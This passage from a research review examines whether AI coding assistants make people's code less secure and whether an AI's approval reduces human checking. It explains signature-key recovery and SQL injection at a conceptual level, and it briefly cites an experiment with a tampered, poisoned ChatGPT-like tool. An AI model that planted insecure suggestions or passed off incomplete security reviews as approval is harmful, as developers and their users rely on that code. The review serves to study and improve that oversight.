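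The researchers gave the assistant to 33 participants, and the other 14 worked without it. About 30% of each group had taken a security class. Everyone could search the web, so both groups could check their code independently. Participants had two hours and each received a $30 gift card.

The analysis covers five tasks: encrypting text, signing a message, opening files from one permitted folder only, adding a student to a database, and writing a number with commas. The researchers dropped a sixth task because its wording was too vague. Only the folder task mentioned a security requirement. The researchers graded each answer separately for security and for whether it worked. They also logged what participants asked the assistant and recorded their screens.

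### Two flaws in working code

A digital signature shows that a message came from the holder of a secret key and that nobody has altered it since. The participants had to use a common method called ECDSA, which needs a fresh random number for every signature. In simplified form, a signature consists of two numbers, r and s, that satisfy

s × k = h + r × x

where h is a number computed from the message, k is the random number and x is the secret key. An outsider can know everything except k and x. One equation isn't enough to find two unknowns, but if the signer uses the same k for two messages, the outsider has two equations and can solve them for the key. With the key, anyone can forge the owner's signature. Trail of Bits' *ECDSA* (2020), a security company's guide, explains that repetition isn't even necessary. If just 4 of the random number's 256 bits are predictable, an attacker who collects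 enough signatures can work out the key.

Only one of the 33 assisted participants (3%) signed the message securely, compared with three of the 14 others (21%). The most common flaw was an unsafe source of random numbers, which came from the software library (a package of ready-made code) people used. But this flaw was about as common without the assistant (64%) as with it (61%). The groups differed more in how many answers the researchers couldn't grade (36% with the assistant and 14% without it), often because the code didn't run.

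The flaw would not necessarily have let an attacker recover the key either. Codex tended to suggest libraries whose own documentation warned that they were insecure, and at least two participants used one called `ecdsa`. Its current documentation, PyPI's *Pure-Python ECDSA and ECDH*, warns against using it in production. Choosing it was a poor decision, but the library normally takes its random numbers from the computer's operating system, which is safe if the system supplies good ones.

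In the database task, participants wrote a program that adds a student's name and age to a table. The unsafe way is to paste the name into the text of the command. This is like having a clerk who follows a note reading "Add a student called ___" and obeys whatever is written in the blank. If someone enters "Ann. Then destroy the files", the clerk adds Ann and destroys the files. Programmers call this attack SQL injection. The safe way is to send the name separately from the command, so that the database treats it only as a name.

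Perry and colleagues report that 36% of assisted participants wrote code open to injection, compared with 7% of unassisted participants. But the results table in their revised paper shows 21% for the unassisted group, which is three people out of 14 instead of one. The table in the version they posted in 2022 shows 7%, so they probably regraded the answers and forgot to update the text. The better comparison to quote is 36% with 21%.

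### Why a passing test can mislead

One participant asked the assistant for code to sign a message, but the code it gave didn't run. The error message showed that a line loading the `ecdsa` library was missing. The participant added the line, wrote tests to check that the code worked, and submitted it once it passed, but it was still insecure. This person had been programming for 44 years but had never taken a security class.

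Running a test is an independent check, and this participant made one without anyone asking. A researcher counting checks would have recorded no failure at all. The problem was that the tests asked whether the program did what it should, while security depends on whether somebody can make it do what it shouldn't. Ordinary tests rarely address that:

| Task | Test that insecure code can pass | Check that could reveal a flaw |
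|---|---|---|
| Signing a message | Sign a message and confirm that the signature is valid | Read the library's documentation |
| Adding a student | Enter an ordinary name and look for it in the table | Enter a name with an apostrophe, such as O'Brien |
| Opening files from one folder | Open a file inside the folder | Request a file using "..", which means "go up one folder" |
| Encrypting text | Encrypt some text, decrypt it and compare | Look up whether experts still consider the method safe |

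The checks in the last column take only a few minutes, and a beginner could do any of them. The hard part is knowing they are necessary. For example, Codex's code for the folder task often checked only that the file's address began with the name of the permitted folder. An address can begin that way and then use ".." to lead outside the folder.

Some flaws are hard to find even when people test for them. According to a draft standard from the IETF, which develops internet standards, automatic tests can't reliably detect poor random numbers in these signatures. So failures often come to light only after an attack. In 2024, for instance, researchers found that PuTTY, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, had been producing valid signatures that exposed one type of key. CERT-EU's *Critical Putty Client Vulnerability* reports that about 60 signatures were enough to recover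 the key.

A passing test probably feels like verification because it could have failed. The participant's code did fail at first, and fixing it was real progress. But if secure and insecure code pass a test equally often, passing it provides no evidence about security. Suppose a programmer thinks there is a 50% chance that the code is insecure. After such a test, the chance is still 50%. If the programmer wrongly believes that the test would catch 80% of insecure programs, the estimate falls to

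(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%

and a proper security check seems only a third as valuable as it is. Under the cost rule, this could be enough to stop someone from making one.

Unlike the AutoCAMS students, who looked at the information without taking it in, this person read the evidence correctly, but it was evidence about something else, so warning people to pay more attention would not help much. SC Media quotes Perry advising skilled programmers to double-check an assistant's output carefully, and saying that people working outside their expertise "should be concerned". But a concerned beginner might well just repeat the same test, which would not provide the missing evidence.

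### Confidence and copying

After the tasks, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I think I solved this task securely" from 1 to 5. The 2022 version of the paper gives the average ratings:

| Task | With AI: secure code | With AI: insecure code | Without AI: secure code | Without AI: insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting text | 3.11 | 3.50 | 3.43 | 2.00 |
| Signing a message | 5.00 | 3.43 | 3.33 | 3.11 |
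| Opening files from one folder | 3.25 | 3.94 | 3.40 | 3.33 |
| Adding a student | 3.42 | 2.71 | 2.88 | 2.00 |
| Writing a number with commas | 3.38 | 3.75 | 3.00 | 2.80 |

Among people whose code was insecure, those with the assistant were more confident on every task. People without the assistant were at least slightly more confident when their code was secure, but this was true for only two tasks among people who had it, and the 5.00 for signing comes from a single person. The assistant seems to have weakened the connection between how secure people's code was and how secure they thought it was.

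However, some of the unassisted averages come from very few people. In the 2022 version, only three unassisted participants had insecure encryption code and only one had an insecure database answer. Perry and colleagues report no significance test for the ratings. The pattern is suggestive because it recurs across tasks, but the same people did all the tasks, so one or two unusually modest participants could have affected the averages for several of them.

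The researchers also measured how often people copied the assistant's output into their own program. On the encryption task, participants without security experience copied 22.4% of outputs, while those with it copied 9.2%. On the database task, the figures were 25.3% and 6.7%. The two groups hardly differed on the signing and folder tasks, and nobody copied any output on the number task.

These figures are harder to interpret because they are shares of outputs, not of people. Participants asked the assistant an average of 4.6 times per task. Someone who copies only the last of five answers has copied 20% of the outputs, while someone who copies only the last of ten has copied 10%. People with security experience may have been more reluctant to accept the code, or they may have asked for more versions before accepting one.

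A person who copies code can still check it by looking up every line. Rewriting code is not always a check, though it may help. Perry and colleagues found that 87% of secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced. Careful editing may have made the code safer, or people who knew about security may have written more of it themselves.

Experience did not always protect people. One participant had been programming for 48 years and had taken a security class. The assistant's encryption code left out the authentication tag, a short value used to detect tampering with the encrypted text. In the study's closest example to approval by silence, the participant took the omission to mean that the tag wasn't necessary and submitted the code without it.

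### Did the assistant reduce checking?

The paper contains only a few direct observations of checking. One participant tested that the signing code worked but did no other checks. Another said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now". Only about 1% of requests to the assistant mentioned security or safety, so participants rarely asked it for secure code or a security review. These observations don't show that using the assistant reduced checking, because the paper doesn't describe how often unassisted participants thought about security or tested for it.

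On the signing task, Perry and colleagues conclude that many assisted participants accepted the AI's solution "without additional verification for security". The 2022 version lacked the words "for security", and adding them made the claim more accurate, since the participant they give as an example wrote tests. They infer the lack of checking from the quality of the code, because assisted participants wrote working code nearly as often as the others (55% compared with 64%) but secure code much less often. However, nine of the 14 unassisted participants also used unsafe random numbers, so they evidently didn't verify this aspect of their code either, or did so without success.

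The researchers also infer that participants who solved the folder task securely either already knew how or found out while searching the web, which people with the assistant "may have been less likely to use". This is as plausible as it was for the film questions, but it is only a suggestion, and the paper doesn't report how many searches either group made. The researchers could probably count them from the screen recordings.

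Even if assisted participants did search the web less, they may not have been skipping a check. People without an assistant search to learn how to do the task, and may come across a security warning on the way. Someone with an assistant could miss that warning without deciding to trust the AI. This would do the same harm as skipping a check, but would need a different remedy. Showing the warning beside the AI's code might help, and Perry and colleagues recommend that programming tools do this with library documentation.

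### How strong is the statistical evidence?

With only 14 people in the unassisted group, each person accounts for seven percentage points. For each task, Perry and colleagues estimated the assistant's effect on security after adjusting for security classes, student status and years of programming. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the assistant had no effect:

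| Task | Fully secure: with AI / without | Insecure: with AI / without | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting text | 21% / 43% | 52% / 14% | 0.018 | 0.01 |
| Signing a message | 3% / 21% | 61% / 64% | 0.166 | 0.02 |
| Writing a number with commas | 21% / 14% | 45% / 57% | 0.254 | 0.03 |
| Adding a student | 36% / 50% | 36% / 21% | 0.279 | 0.04 |
| Opening files from one folder | 12% / 29% | 73% / 50% | 0.562 | 0.05 |

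The remaining answers were partly secure or impossible to grade. "Insecure" is used here as in the researchers' analysis, so for the signing and number tasks it includes some answers they graded as partly secure.

The thresholds are stricter than the usual 0.05 because running five tests makes it more likely that at least one will produce a striking result by chance. If the assistant had no effect on any task and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would still be 0.018 or lower about 9% of the time. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.01, the next with 0.02, and so on. None of the five results meets its threshold, including the encryption result, which is by far the strongest.

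When the researchers combined all five tasks, they estimated that the odds of a secure answer were about 47% lower with the assistant, similar to the estimated effect of never having taken a security class. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 72% lower to 2% higher (p = 0.056). The combined analysis also lists no adjustment for each person contributing several answers. Answers from the same person tend to be alike, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

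The paper's text gives lower p-values, such as 0.039 for signing and 0.041 for the database task. These come from separate tests of particular outcomes, and the outcome differs by task (secure answers for signing, injection flaws for the database). The signing result is also fragile. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.07. If one of the three secure unassisted answers had been insecure, the p-value would be about 0.21. For the database task, the corrected comparison of 36% with 21% gives a p-value of about 0.50, so chance could easily explain the difference.

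In *Why Most Results of Socio-Technical Security User Studies Are False*, Groß (2021) examined 431 statistical results from 146 studies of how people deal with computer security and concluded that most of the positive ones were probably false. That estimate depends on assumptions about how many of the effects researchers test are real, but it is a good reason not to rely on a single small study with borderline results.

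Codex probably did make people's encryption code less secure. Seventeen of the 33 assisted participants wrote insecure code, compared with two of the 14 others, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.02 before any correction for multiple tests. A likely reason is that assisted participants more often used trivial ciphers, such as replacing each letter with another, and most of those ciphers came from the assistant.

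The combined result also makes it unlikely that Codex improved security much overall. This applies to one obsolete model, and *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023) found that people generally wrote more secure code with AI on the harder of its problems. The Stanford experiment gives some reason to think that an assistant can leave people more confident in insecure code, but it did not measure whether using the assistant made them check that code less.

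## Later studies of AI assistants and code security

Unlike the Stanford experiment, most later studies found that people's code was about as secure with an AI assistant as without one, and often insecure either way. These studies used other tasks, languages and models, but they too mainly graded finished code, so they seldom show whether anyone checked the code before submitting it.

### Three early follow-ups

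In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C, a language in which small memory-handling mistakes can let an attacker take control of a program. Half of the students had an AI assistant running on a version of Codex.

On average, students with the assistant wrote up to 22% fewer severe bugs per line, depending on which code the researchers counted. Later papers sometimes summarise the result as an increase in critical bugs of up to 10%, but 10% was the largest increase the researchers were willing to tolerate when they tested whether the assistant made code meaningfully worse. The test ruled out a larger increase for code that compiled, meaning that a computer could turn it into a program (p = 0.04), but narrowly failed to rule one out for code that also passed basic tests (p = 0.06).

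The result depends on whether bugs are counted per function (a self-contained part of the program) or in total, because students with the assistant wrote longer programs. They averaged 2.21 severe bugs per function that compiled, compared with 2.09 for the others. But they also completed more of the assignment, with 204 functions that compiled against 139, so they handed in 451 severe bugs in total, compared with 290. An assistant can therefore increase the number of serious bugs people produce even if the quality of each piece of code stays about the same.

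In *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, a look back at the study, Sandoval (2026) points out that nearly everyone makes mistakes in C, which could hide a difference between the groups. Sandoval also warns that "no worse than control" does not mean safe, and that the answer could differ for a web application.

*A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* had only 25 participants, who each worked on one problem with GitHub's Copilot assistant and one without it. On the harder problem, the median security score was 54 out of 100 with Copilot and 42 without it, but a gap that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.36). Of the 17 people who produced working solutions to both problems, eight wrote more secure code with Copilot and nine without it. Later papers nevertheless cite the study as evidence that AI helps with difficult problems.

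*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh et al., 2023) reports an experiment with 30 professional developers, which found that insecure code was more common with a tampered ChatGPT-like tool than with no tool. This shows that professionals often accept bad suggestions, but the experiment didn't measure how often an ordinary assistant makes them.

### Freelancers with free, paid or no Gemini

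The results of the largest experiment lean the opposite way from those of the Stanford study. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) analysed 159 developers, most of them freelancers, hired through the online marketplace Upwork. One third used the free version of Google's Gemini, one third used the paid version, and the rest had no AI. Everyone wrote part of a website in Python that let users register, log in, and save or delete links. The researchers asked all the developers to pay attention to security and allowed them to consult any other source.

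The researchers then looked for five flaws in the 138 programs that worked, and gave each program a point for every flaw it avoided:

| Share of programs with each flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores passwords unsafely | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| Open to SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Lets one visitor's text run as code in another's browser | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Lets another website act in a logged-in user's name | 96% | 93% | 96% |
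| Fails to check that input is valid | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| **Average score out of 5** | **1.81** | **2.07** | **2.26** |

The differences in average score were not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Gemini may still have had a small effect, which the study could easily have missed because the researchers had planned the sample to detect medium-sized effects. They also excluded seven people from the group without AI who admitted to using it. If others used it without admitting it, the groups would look more alike than they should.

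Gemini probably did help participants store passwords securely. A simple test comparing all participants who had Gemini with all those who didn't gives a p-value of about 0.01, without correcting for the five flaws examined. Several participants reported that Gemini had suggested the standard remedy. Almost nobody, with or without AI, dealt with the risk from other websites, and only four people mentioned trying.

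Programming experience improved security modestly. Each additional standard deviation of experience (about five years) raised the odds of avoiding a flaw by either 43%, the figure in the paper's text, or 23%, the figure in its results table. On either estimate, experience left most of the variation in scores unexplained.

Security experience did not help at all. People who had some averaged 1.95 points, and people who had none averaged 2.20. The latter are the non-experts in this study, and they seem to have gained the most from Gemini:

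| Average score out of 5 | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security experience | 1.80 | 2.12 | 2.68 |
| Some security experience | 1.81 | 2.04 | 2.00 |

The difference between 1.80 and 2.68 would be statistically significant if it were the only comparison (p ≈ 0.03), but it is one of several in the table, and each group had about 20 people. Jost and colleagues suggest that the less experienced participants may have relied on Gemini more directly or asked it more pointed questions about security. If they did rely on it more, Gemini could have both reduced their checking and improved their code.

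Participants' accounts of checking varied widely. One searched Google for what Gemini had said "just to make sure", while another trusted the code because they didn't know enough about security to tell whether it was insecure. Forty-one said they trusted Gemini's suggestions because they could verify them from their own knowledge or other sources. These are self-reports given after the task, and the researchers did not observe participants at work.

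On a questionnaire given to all participants, 90 people said they had used official documentation and 84 said they had used Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The paper gives these counts for all three groups combined. Separate counts for each group would show whether people with Gemini were less likely to consult those sources than people without it.

### Professional developers who thought their code was secure

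Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, tested both whether people write insecure code and whether they recognise it. Forty-four professional developers each did one Java task with Copilot, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another without AI. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to count a user's unread emails through OAuth, a system that lets a program use someone's Google account without knowing the password. The researchers told the developers that their code's security would be assessed, and let them search the internet.

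Every developer completed the connection task, taking an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without it. On the harder email task, 20 of 22 developers produced working code with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it.

None of the programs the researchers assessed was fully secure in either condition. In the connection task, for example, a program should check that the server's certificate, a kind of digital identity document, is genuine and that it belongs to the server the program is connecting to. None of the 44 programs included the second check.

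After each task, the developers rated their agreement with the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely". Mousavi and colleagues give the answers as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of people:

| Answer | With Copilot | Without Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 31 | 31 |
| Neutral | 10 | 5 |
| Disagreed | 3 | 8 |

The same number of people were wrongly confident with Copilot as without it. Copilot may have made a few people less willing to call their code insecure, but the researchers found no significant effect. This differs from the Stanford study, in which people with insecure code were more confident if they had used the assistant. Confidence also hardly varied in Jost and colleagues' experiment, averaging 5.2 out of 7 without AI and 5.4 to 5.5 with it.

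Only seven of the developers mentioned security in their requests to Copilot, and five of those had copied the wording from the task description. They knew that the researchers would assess security, so they probably had not forgotten that it mattered. They may have assumed that Copilot would take care of it, or they may not have known what to ask for.

### Watching people accept code

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, watched developers as they worked rather than relying on finished code. They interviewed 15 professionals about security and then observed 14 of them using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each participant chose a task, such as letting website users edit their profiles. The tasks deliberately didn't mention security, but each contained a security problem that a careful developer might notice.

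Twelve of the 14 sessions ended without the participant catching such a problem. These participants either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had the flaw. One of the other two, who had only about a year and a half of professional experience, noticed that the new profile feature took the user's identity from the incoming request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked Gemini whether any security concerns remained and learned of a way for attackers to overload the system. The question was useful, but asking the AI is not independent verification, so only one of the 14 participants found an unstated problem without the AI's help.

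Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI shifts developers' thinking about security from when they write code to when they review it. Some interviews support this. One developer said, "I become lazy with AI tools", and described no longer reading code line by line. But the study had no group without AI, and Mousavi and colleagues' results suggest that developers working alone also miss many problems. With so few sessions, the true share of people who would catch a problem could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 43%.

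The setting may also have encouraged participants to accept the code. They were unpaid, nobody was going to use what they wrote, and one said the same result would not have been good enough at work. But the researchers had just interviewed them about security, which should have made them more alert than usual.

### Why the results differ

The four studies that compared ordinary assistants with no assistant differ from the Stanford experiment, and from each other, in almost every respect:

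| Study | Participants | Language | Time allowed | AI | Security with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | 47, mostly students | Python, JavaScript, C | 2 hours | Codex | Probably worse for encryption, otherwise uncertain |
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students | C | 2 weeks | Codex | Slightly better per line, slightly worse per function |
| *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* | 25, mostly students | C | 1 hour per problem | Copilot | No significant difference |
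| Jost and colleagues | 159, mostly freelancers | Python | 2 days | Gemini | Better on average, but not significantly |
| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | Java | 2 hours | Copilot (GPT-4o) | No significant difference |

AI can do more harm on tasks that people usually get right without it. In the Stanford encryption task, few people without AI wrote insecure code, so bad suggestions could greatly increase the error rate. When everyone omits the certificate check without AI, Copilot cannot raise the error rate any further.

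Programming languages and software libraries matter because some prevent mistakes automatically. Java's standard tools reject untrusted certificates unless the programmer overrides them, and only three of the 44 developers did so. The programmer must add the check that a certificate belongs to the right server, and none of the developers did. Studying only the first mistake would therefore have made the developers look much more careful than studying only the second.

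Newer models may also give better suggestions. In the Stanford study, SQL injection flaws were more common with Codex than without it, while among Jost and colleagues' freelancers they were less common with Gemini. Better models could explain the reversal, but chance could explain either difference, and the freelancers had also been told to pay attention to security.

Instructions about security can improve the code in both groups, but the AI receives them only if participants include them in their requests. In the Stanford study, only one task mentioned a security requirement. Mousavi and colleagues told everyone that security counted, and most developers still asked Copilot only for code that worked. Studies that give the same instructions can therefore get different results because their participants write different requests.

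Egli and Balebako (2026) argue in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* that unequal instructions, tasks and measures have produced many of the contradictions in this field. They recommend testing whether code works before grading its security. This avoids giving credit to a program that is safe only because it does nothing, but it can distort the comparison. In the email task, twice as many developers produced working code with Copilot as without it. The working programs written without Copilot probably came from the more capable developers, so comparing only working programs could make Copilot look worse for security than it is.

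### Equal security without equal checking

If people's code is equally secure with and without AI, it is tempting to conclude that they check it equally carefully. But the security of finished code depends on the quality of the first draft as well as on checking. If a check always leads to a repair when it finds a flaw, then

chance of a flaw in the finished code = d × (1 − v × e)

where d is the chance of a flaw in the first draft, v is the share of people who check, and e is the catch rate. Here is an example with invented numbers:

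| | Flaw in first draft (d) | People who check (v) | Catch rate (e) | Flaw in finished code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 60% | 50% | 40% | 48% |
| With AI | 50% | 10% | 40% | 48% |

In this example, AI reduces checking by four-fifths, but a study that graded only the finished code would find no difference, because the better first drafts make up for the missing checks. People could also check more because they distrust the AI and still end up with code no safer than before.

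Under the same equation, more checking might not improve security. If people look only for the wrong things, e is zero and v makes no difference. The experienced programmer in the Stanford study, for example, tested whether signatures worked but not whether they were safe.

Mousavi and colleagues could measure checking more directly. They recorded each developer's screen, and every developer worked both with and without AI, so the researchers could count how often developers opened documentation or tested for a flaw in each condition.

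### Asking an AI whether code is secure

In the experiments so far, people mostly received code without a verdict on its security. Many users now explicitly tell the AI to make a program secure or ask whether it already is, but only the second is a request for approval.

Andročec (2026) tested the first in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*. Andročec wrote 100 descriptions of web applications and gave each to two AI tools that build complete programs, Claude Code and Codex CLI (which runs on a far newer model than the Codex in the Stanford study). Each tool built every application twice, once from the description alone and once with an added paragraph of security requirements. Automatic scanners then examined all 400 applications.

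The extra paragraph reduced the average number of findings per application from 20.1 to 13.5. Serious findings in the code that the tools wrote themselves fell from 103 to 54. However, the tools also installed about twice as many packages of other people's code, and serious warnings about known flaws in those packages rose from 198 to 344. The number of warnings per package did not rise, so the packages were no worse on average. Some of them were unnecessary. When the description mentioned no users or accounts, the tools still installed a package for logins or sessions in 36 of 38 cases with the paragraph, compared with 17 of 38 without it.

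No people took part, and Andročec did not confirm that attackers could exploit the flaws. But the experiment shows that asking for security helps and still leaves much to check. A novice who asks for a secure application and gets one that works could easily assume that it is secure. Even someone who read all the code that the AI wrote would not see the flaws in installed packages. One of the scanners, npm audit, compares a program's packages with a public list of known flaws. Running it takes a single command and no skill in reading code, so many novices could use it as an independent check.

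Mousavi and colleagues provide the best evidence in these studies on the second kind of request. After their experiment, they reopened 38 of the developers' conversations with Copilot and asked it to review the code and improve it according to good security practice. In the connection task, it corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated or unspecified encryption standards. It added the missing certificate check in 42% of cases, recommended it in 45% of the rest, and did neither in about a third of all cases. In the email task, its advice about storing passwords and keys was sensible, but its reviews never covered three other flaws that every program had.

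A review like this can mislead because it is partly right. Someone who sees Copilot fix an outdated standard has good reason to think that it understands security, and may take its silence on everything else as approval. How much that silence is worth depends on the flaw. Suppose a person thinks there is a 60% chance that a program has a particular flaw, and that a reviewer never objects to sound code. If the reviewer notices the flaw 68% of the time, as Copilot did with the certificate check, the chance of a flaw after a review that doesn't mention it is

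(0.6 × 0.32) / (0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4) ≈ 32%

The same calculation allows a rough comparison with the developers' own judgement. Only four of the 44 (9%) said that their solution to the connection task was insecure:

| Who finds nothing wrong? | Share of flawed programs noticed | Chance of a flaw afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | 9% | 58% |
| Copilot, for the missing certificate check | 68% | 32% |
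| Copilot, for the three flaws it never mentioned | 0% | 60% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the developers, because they rated their work as a whole and nobody had asked them to review it again. Even so, for the certificate check, approval from a mediocre AI reviewer was better evidence than the confidence of the professional who wrote the code. For the other three flaws, the AI's approval was useless as evidence, and a user who doesn't already know about those flaws can't tell when the approval is useful.

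GPT-4o is also well behind current models. Models released in 2026 find many real vulnerabilities, so their approval can be much more informative than a novice's own inspection. As in the treasurer example, a novice may then have good reason to accept it without a further check. But the value of a model's approval depends on the share of flaws it misses, which can't be inferred from the number it has found.

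An AI reviewer can also find fault with sound code. None of these studies measured how often that happens, but one shows what it might lead to. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) asked GPT-4o to improve each of ten programs they had vetted as secure, ten times in a row. The changes introduced 158 flaws when they asked for new features, and still introduced 38 when they asked it to review the code for vulnerabilities and make it more secure. In some cases, GPT-4o replaced reliable encryption functions with its own versions. The request implied that something needed fixing, so this is not a false-alarm rate. A person reviewing each change might also have prevented some of the damage. But the study suggests that someone who keeps asking for improvements until the AI has no more to offer could end up with worse code.

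Getting a useful review also doesn't guarantee that people will act on it. One developer in Mousavi and colleagues' study finished the email task and asked Copilot to review the code's security. Copilot recommended several changes, including safer storage for the keys to the user's account. The developer, who reported being highly familiar with security, ended the task without changing the code.

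## When approval reduces checking, and what restores it

Most experiments on AI-assisted code graded finished programs, and studies in other fields have a similar gap. Among the main experiments with non-experts, only the one on prescribing counted independent checks both with and without the AI's approval:

| Study | Participants | Form of approval | Did it measure checking? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
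| Skitka | 80 undergraduates | Silence about an event | No, only missed events | Missed 2.44 of 6 events with the aid, 0.18 without it |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 56 trained engineering students | Diagnosis to confirm | Yes, but only with the aid | Completed 93.5% of necessary steps; 18 of 42 followed a wrong diagnosis |
| Lyell and colleagues | 120 medical students | No warning about a medicine | Yes, with and without the software | Lookups of the dangerous medicine fell from 47% to 15% |
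| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Suggested rating | No | Beginners rated 80% correctly after correct suggestions, 20% after wrong ones |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 breast screening readers | No mark on a cancer | Partly, through recalls and eye tracking | Found 71% of these cancers without AI, 39% with it |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | 3,132 lay people | Answer to a question | No | Declined 17–44% of questions without AI, 1–8% with it |
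| Röthlingshöfer and colleagues | 81 lay people | Agreement with a first choice | Only decision time | Decided in 2.7 seconds after agreement, 6.0 after disagreement |
| Perry and colleagues | 47 people, mostly students | Code without a warning | Not in a way that allows comparison | Encryption code probably less secure, otherwise uncertain |
| Jost and colleagues | 159 developers, mostly freelancers | Code without a warning | Only through self-reports | No significant difference in security |

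The other experiments are more useful for explaining when approval is likely to reduce checking. Under the rule from the treasurer example, whether someone checks depends on how much time and effort a check takes, whether they could catch an error, how much an error would matter, and how likely an error seems. Past experience of failure affects how likely an error seems.

### Why the results differ

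The effort required to check may explain why approval stopped many of the medical students from opening a reference page but didn't stop the pharmacists from looking at the pills, though the pharmacists were also more expert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. The extra effort was in correcting a suggestion rather than checking it, so some people may have noticed a mistake and left it.

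Even an easy check is little help to someone who can't tell what it shows, like the programmer whose tests couldn't reveal an unsafe signature. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants and concluded that professional experience is the most important protection against automation bias. The experiments most often measured agreement with wrong advice, so this conclusion is more about errors than about checking. Teaching can provide some of the protection. In one of the experiments, students evaluating loans relied less on an AI's wrong predictions when the researchers gave them knowledge about lending.

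But experience may protect people less from mistaken approval than from false alarms. In the mammogram experiment, beginners were more likely than specialists to accept a rating that was too suspicious, but Romeo and Conti report that all three groups made similar numbers of omission errors. They also cite five experiments in which people had more trouble noticing a target the AI had missed than rejecting a false alarm. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their aircraft experiment tested only commission errors, so the cadets' advantage over the public may not extend to problems an AI fails to flag.

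The stakes were low in nearly all of these experiments. A wrong repair in AutoCAMS meant a little extra work, and a wrong answer about a film cost at most ten cents. Even that small penalty made people rely on the AI slightly less, but in a monitoring simulation that Romeo and Conti describe, people in the high-risk group trusted an automated system more, regardless of its reliability.

Seeing a system fail has a clearer effect, as it did for the AutoCAMS students after a single early failure. Romeo and Conti describe a similar result among 116 people using an AI system. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors than those who saw its strengths first, but also underestimated what it could do.

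### Mazes that are easy or hard to check

If people weigh the effort of checking against the consequences of an error, they should accept fewer wrong answers when checking is easier or errors matter more. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this with 731 people recruited online. Participants looked for which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. In most of the experiments, the AI was right 80% of the time, about as often as people in a pilot study who worked alone. The researchers measured how often participants accepted a wrong exit from the AI.

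Some participants saw only the exit the AI suggested, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route always went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake. The route made no difference in the smallest mazes, which people could easily solve themselves. The researchers expected it to help in the medium-sized mazes, but found no clear effect there. In the largest mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits.

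The format of the route mattered too. Participants who got written directions ("left, left, up"), which they had to follow step by step, accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the route highlighted, and about as many as people who saw no route. In the easiest version to check, the route turned blue after it went through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit, but they saw only about 45 wrong suggestions in total, so the true acceptance rate could still be several percent.

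In another experiment, 114 people earned one cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was higher. During practice, the AI had been wrong one time in five, so even a perfect check was worth roughly 0.2 cents with the low bonus and 10 cents with the high one. At the researchers' usual rate of pay, about one cent for every three seconds, a check was worth making only if it took less than about 0.6 seconds with the low bonus or 30 seconds with the high one. Someone who accepted every suggestion for one cent was therefore not necessarily biased.

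Finally, the researchers offered 76 people a choice of 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for doing it with an explanation too. In medium-sized mazes, people gave up about 19 more credits for the highlighted route than for the written directions. The difference was worth less than two cents, but someone who planned to accept the suggestion anyway would have had little reason to pay for a route.

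These results are good evidence that people respond to effort and rewards, but Vasconcelos and colleagues did not record checking itself. Someone who tries to solve a large maze, gets lost and accepts the AI's exit has tried to check. The comparison between easy and medium-sized mazes therefore does not separate the effort of checking from the ability to catch an error. The bonus experiment is more convincing because the same people did equally large mazes for different rewards.

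### Errors that effort doesn't explain

The economic account explains less well why some people check and still miss the error. In the two larger AutoCAMS experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed to reject it. They had already done most of the work of checking, so unwillingness to open the readings can't explain their mistake.

Paying attention also takes effort, so these students may have saved effort by not thinking about what they opened. But this explanation makes the account harder to test, because any missed error could then count as saved effort. It also doesn't fit well with a choice made in advance, since a person who had decided that the check wasn't worthwhile could have skipped the clicks too. In terms of the rule, approval seems to lower both the catch rate and the perceived chance of an error.

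Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found a similar problem in a task where participants could check the AI almost at a glance. They decided whether pictures of fictional tissue showed a disease by judging whether most of the cells were dark or light. The AI's answer appeared above each picture. It was right about 50 of the 60 pictures but always wrong about one type. In the third experiment, people without AI misclassified 4% of these pictures, while people who had the AI and no warning about its errors misclassified 35%.

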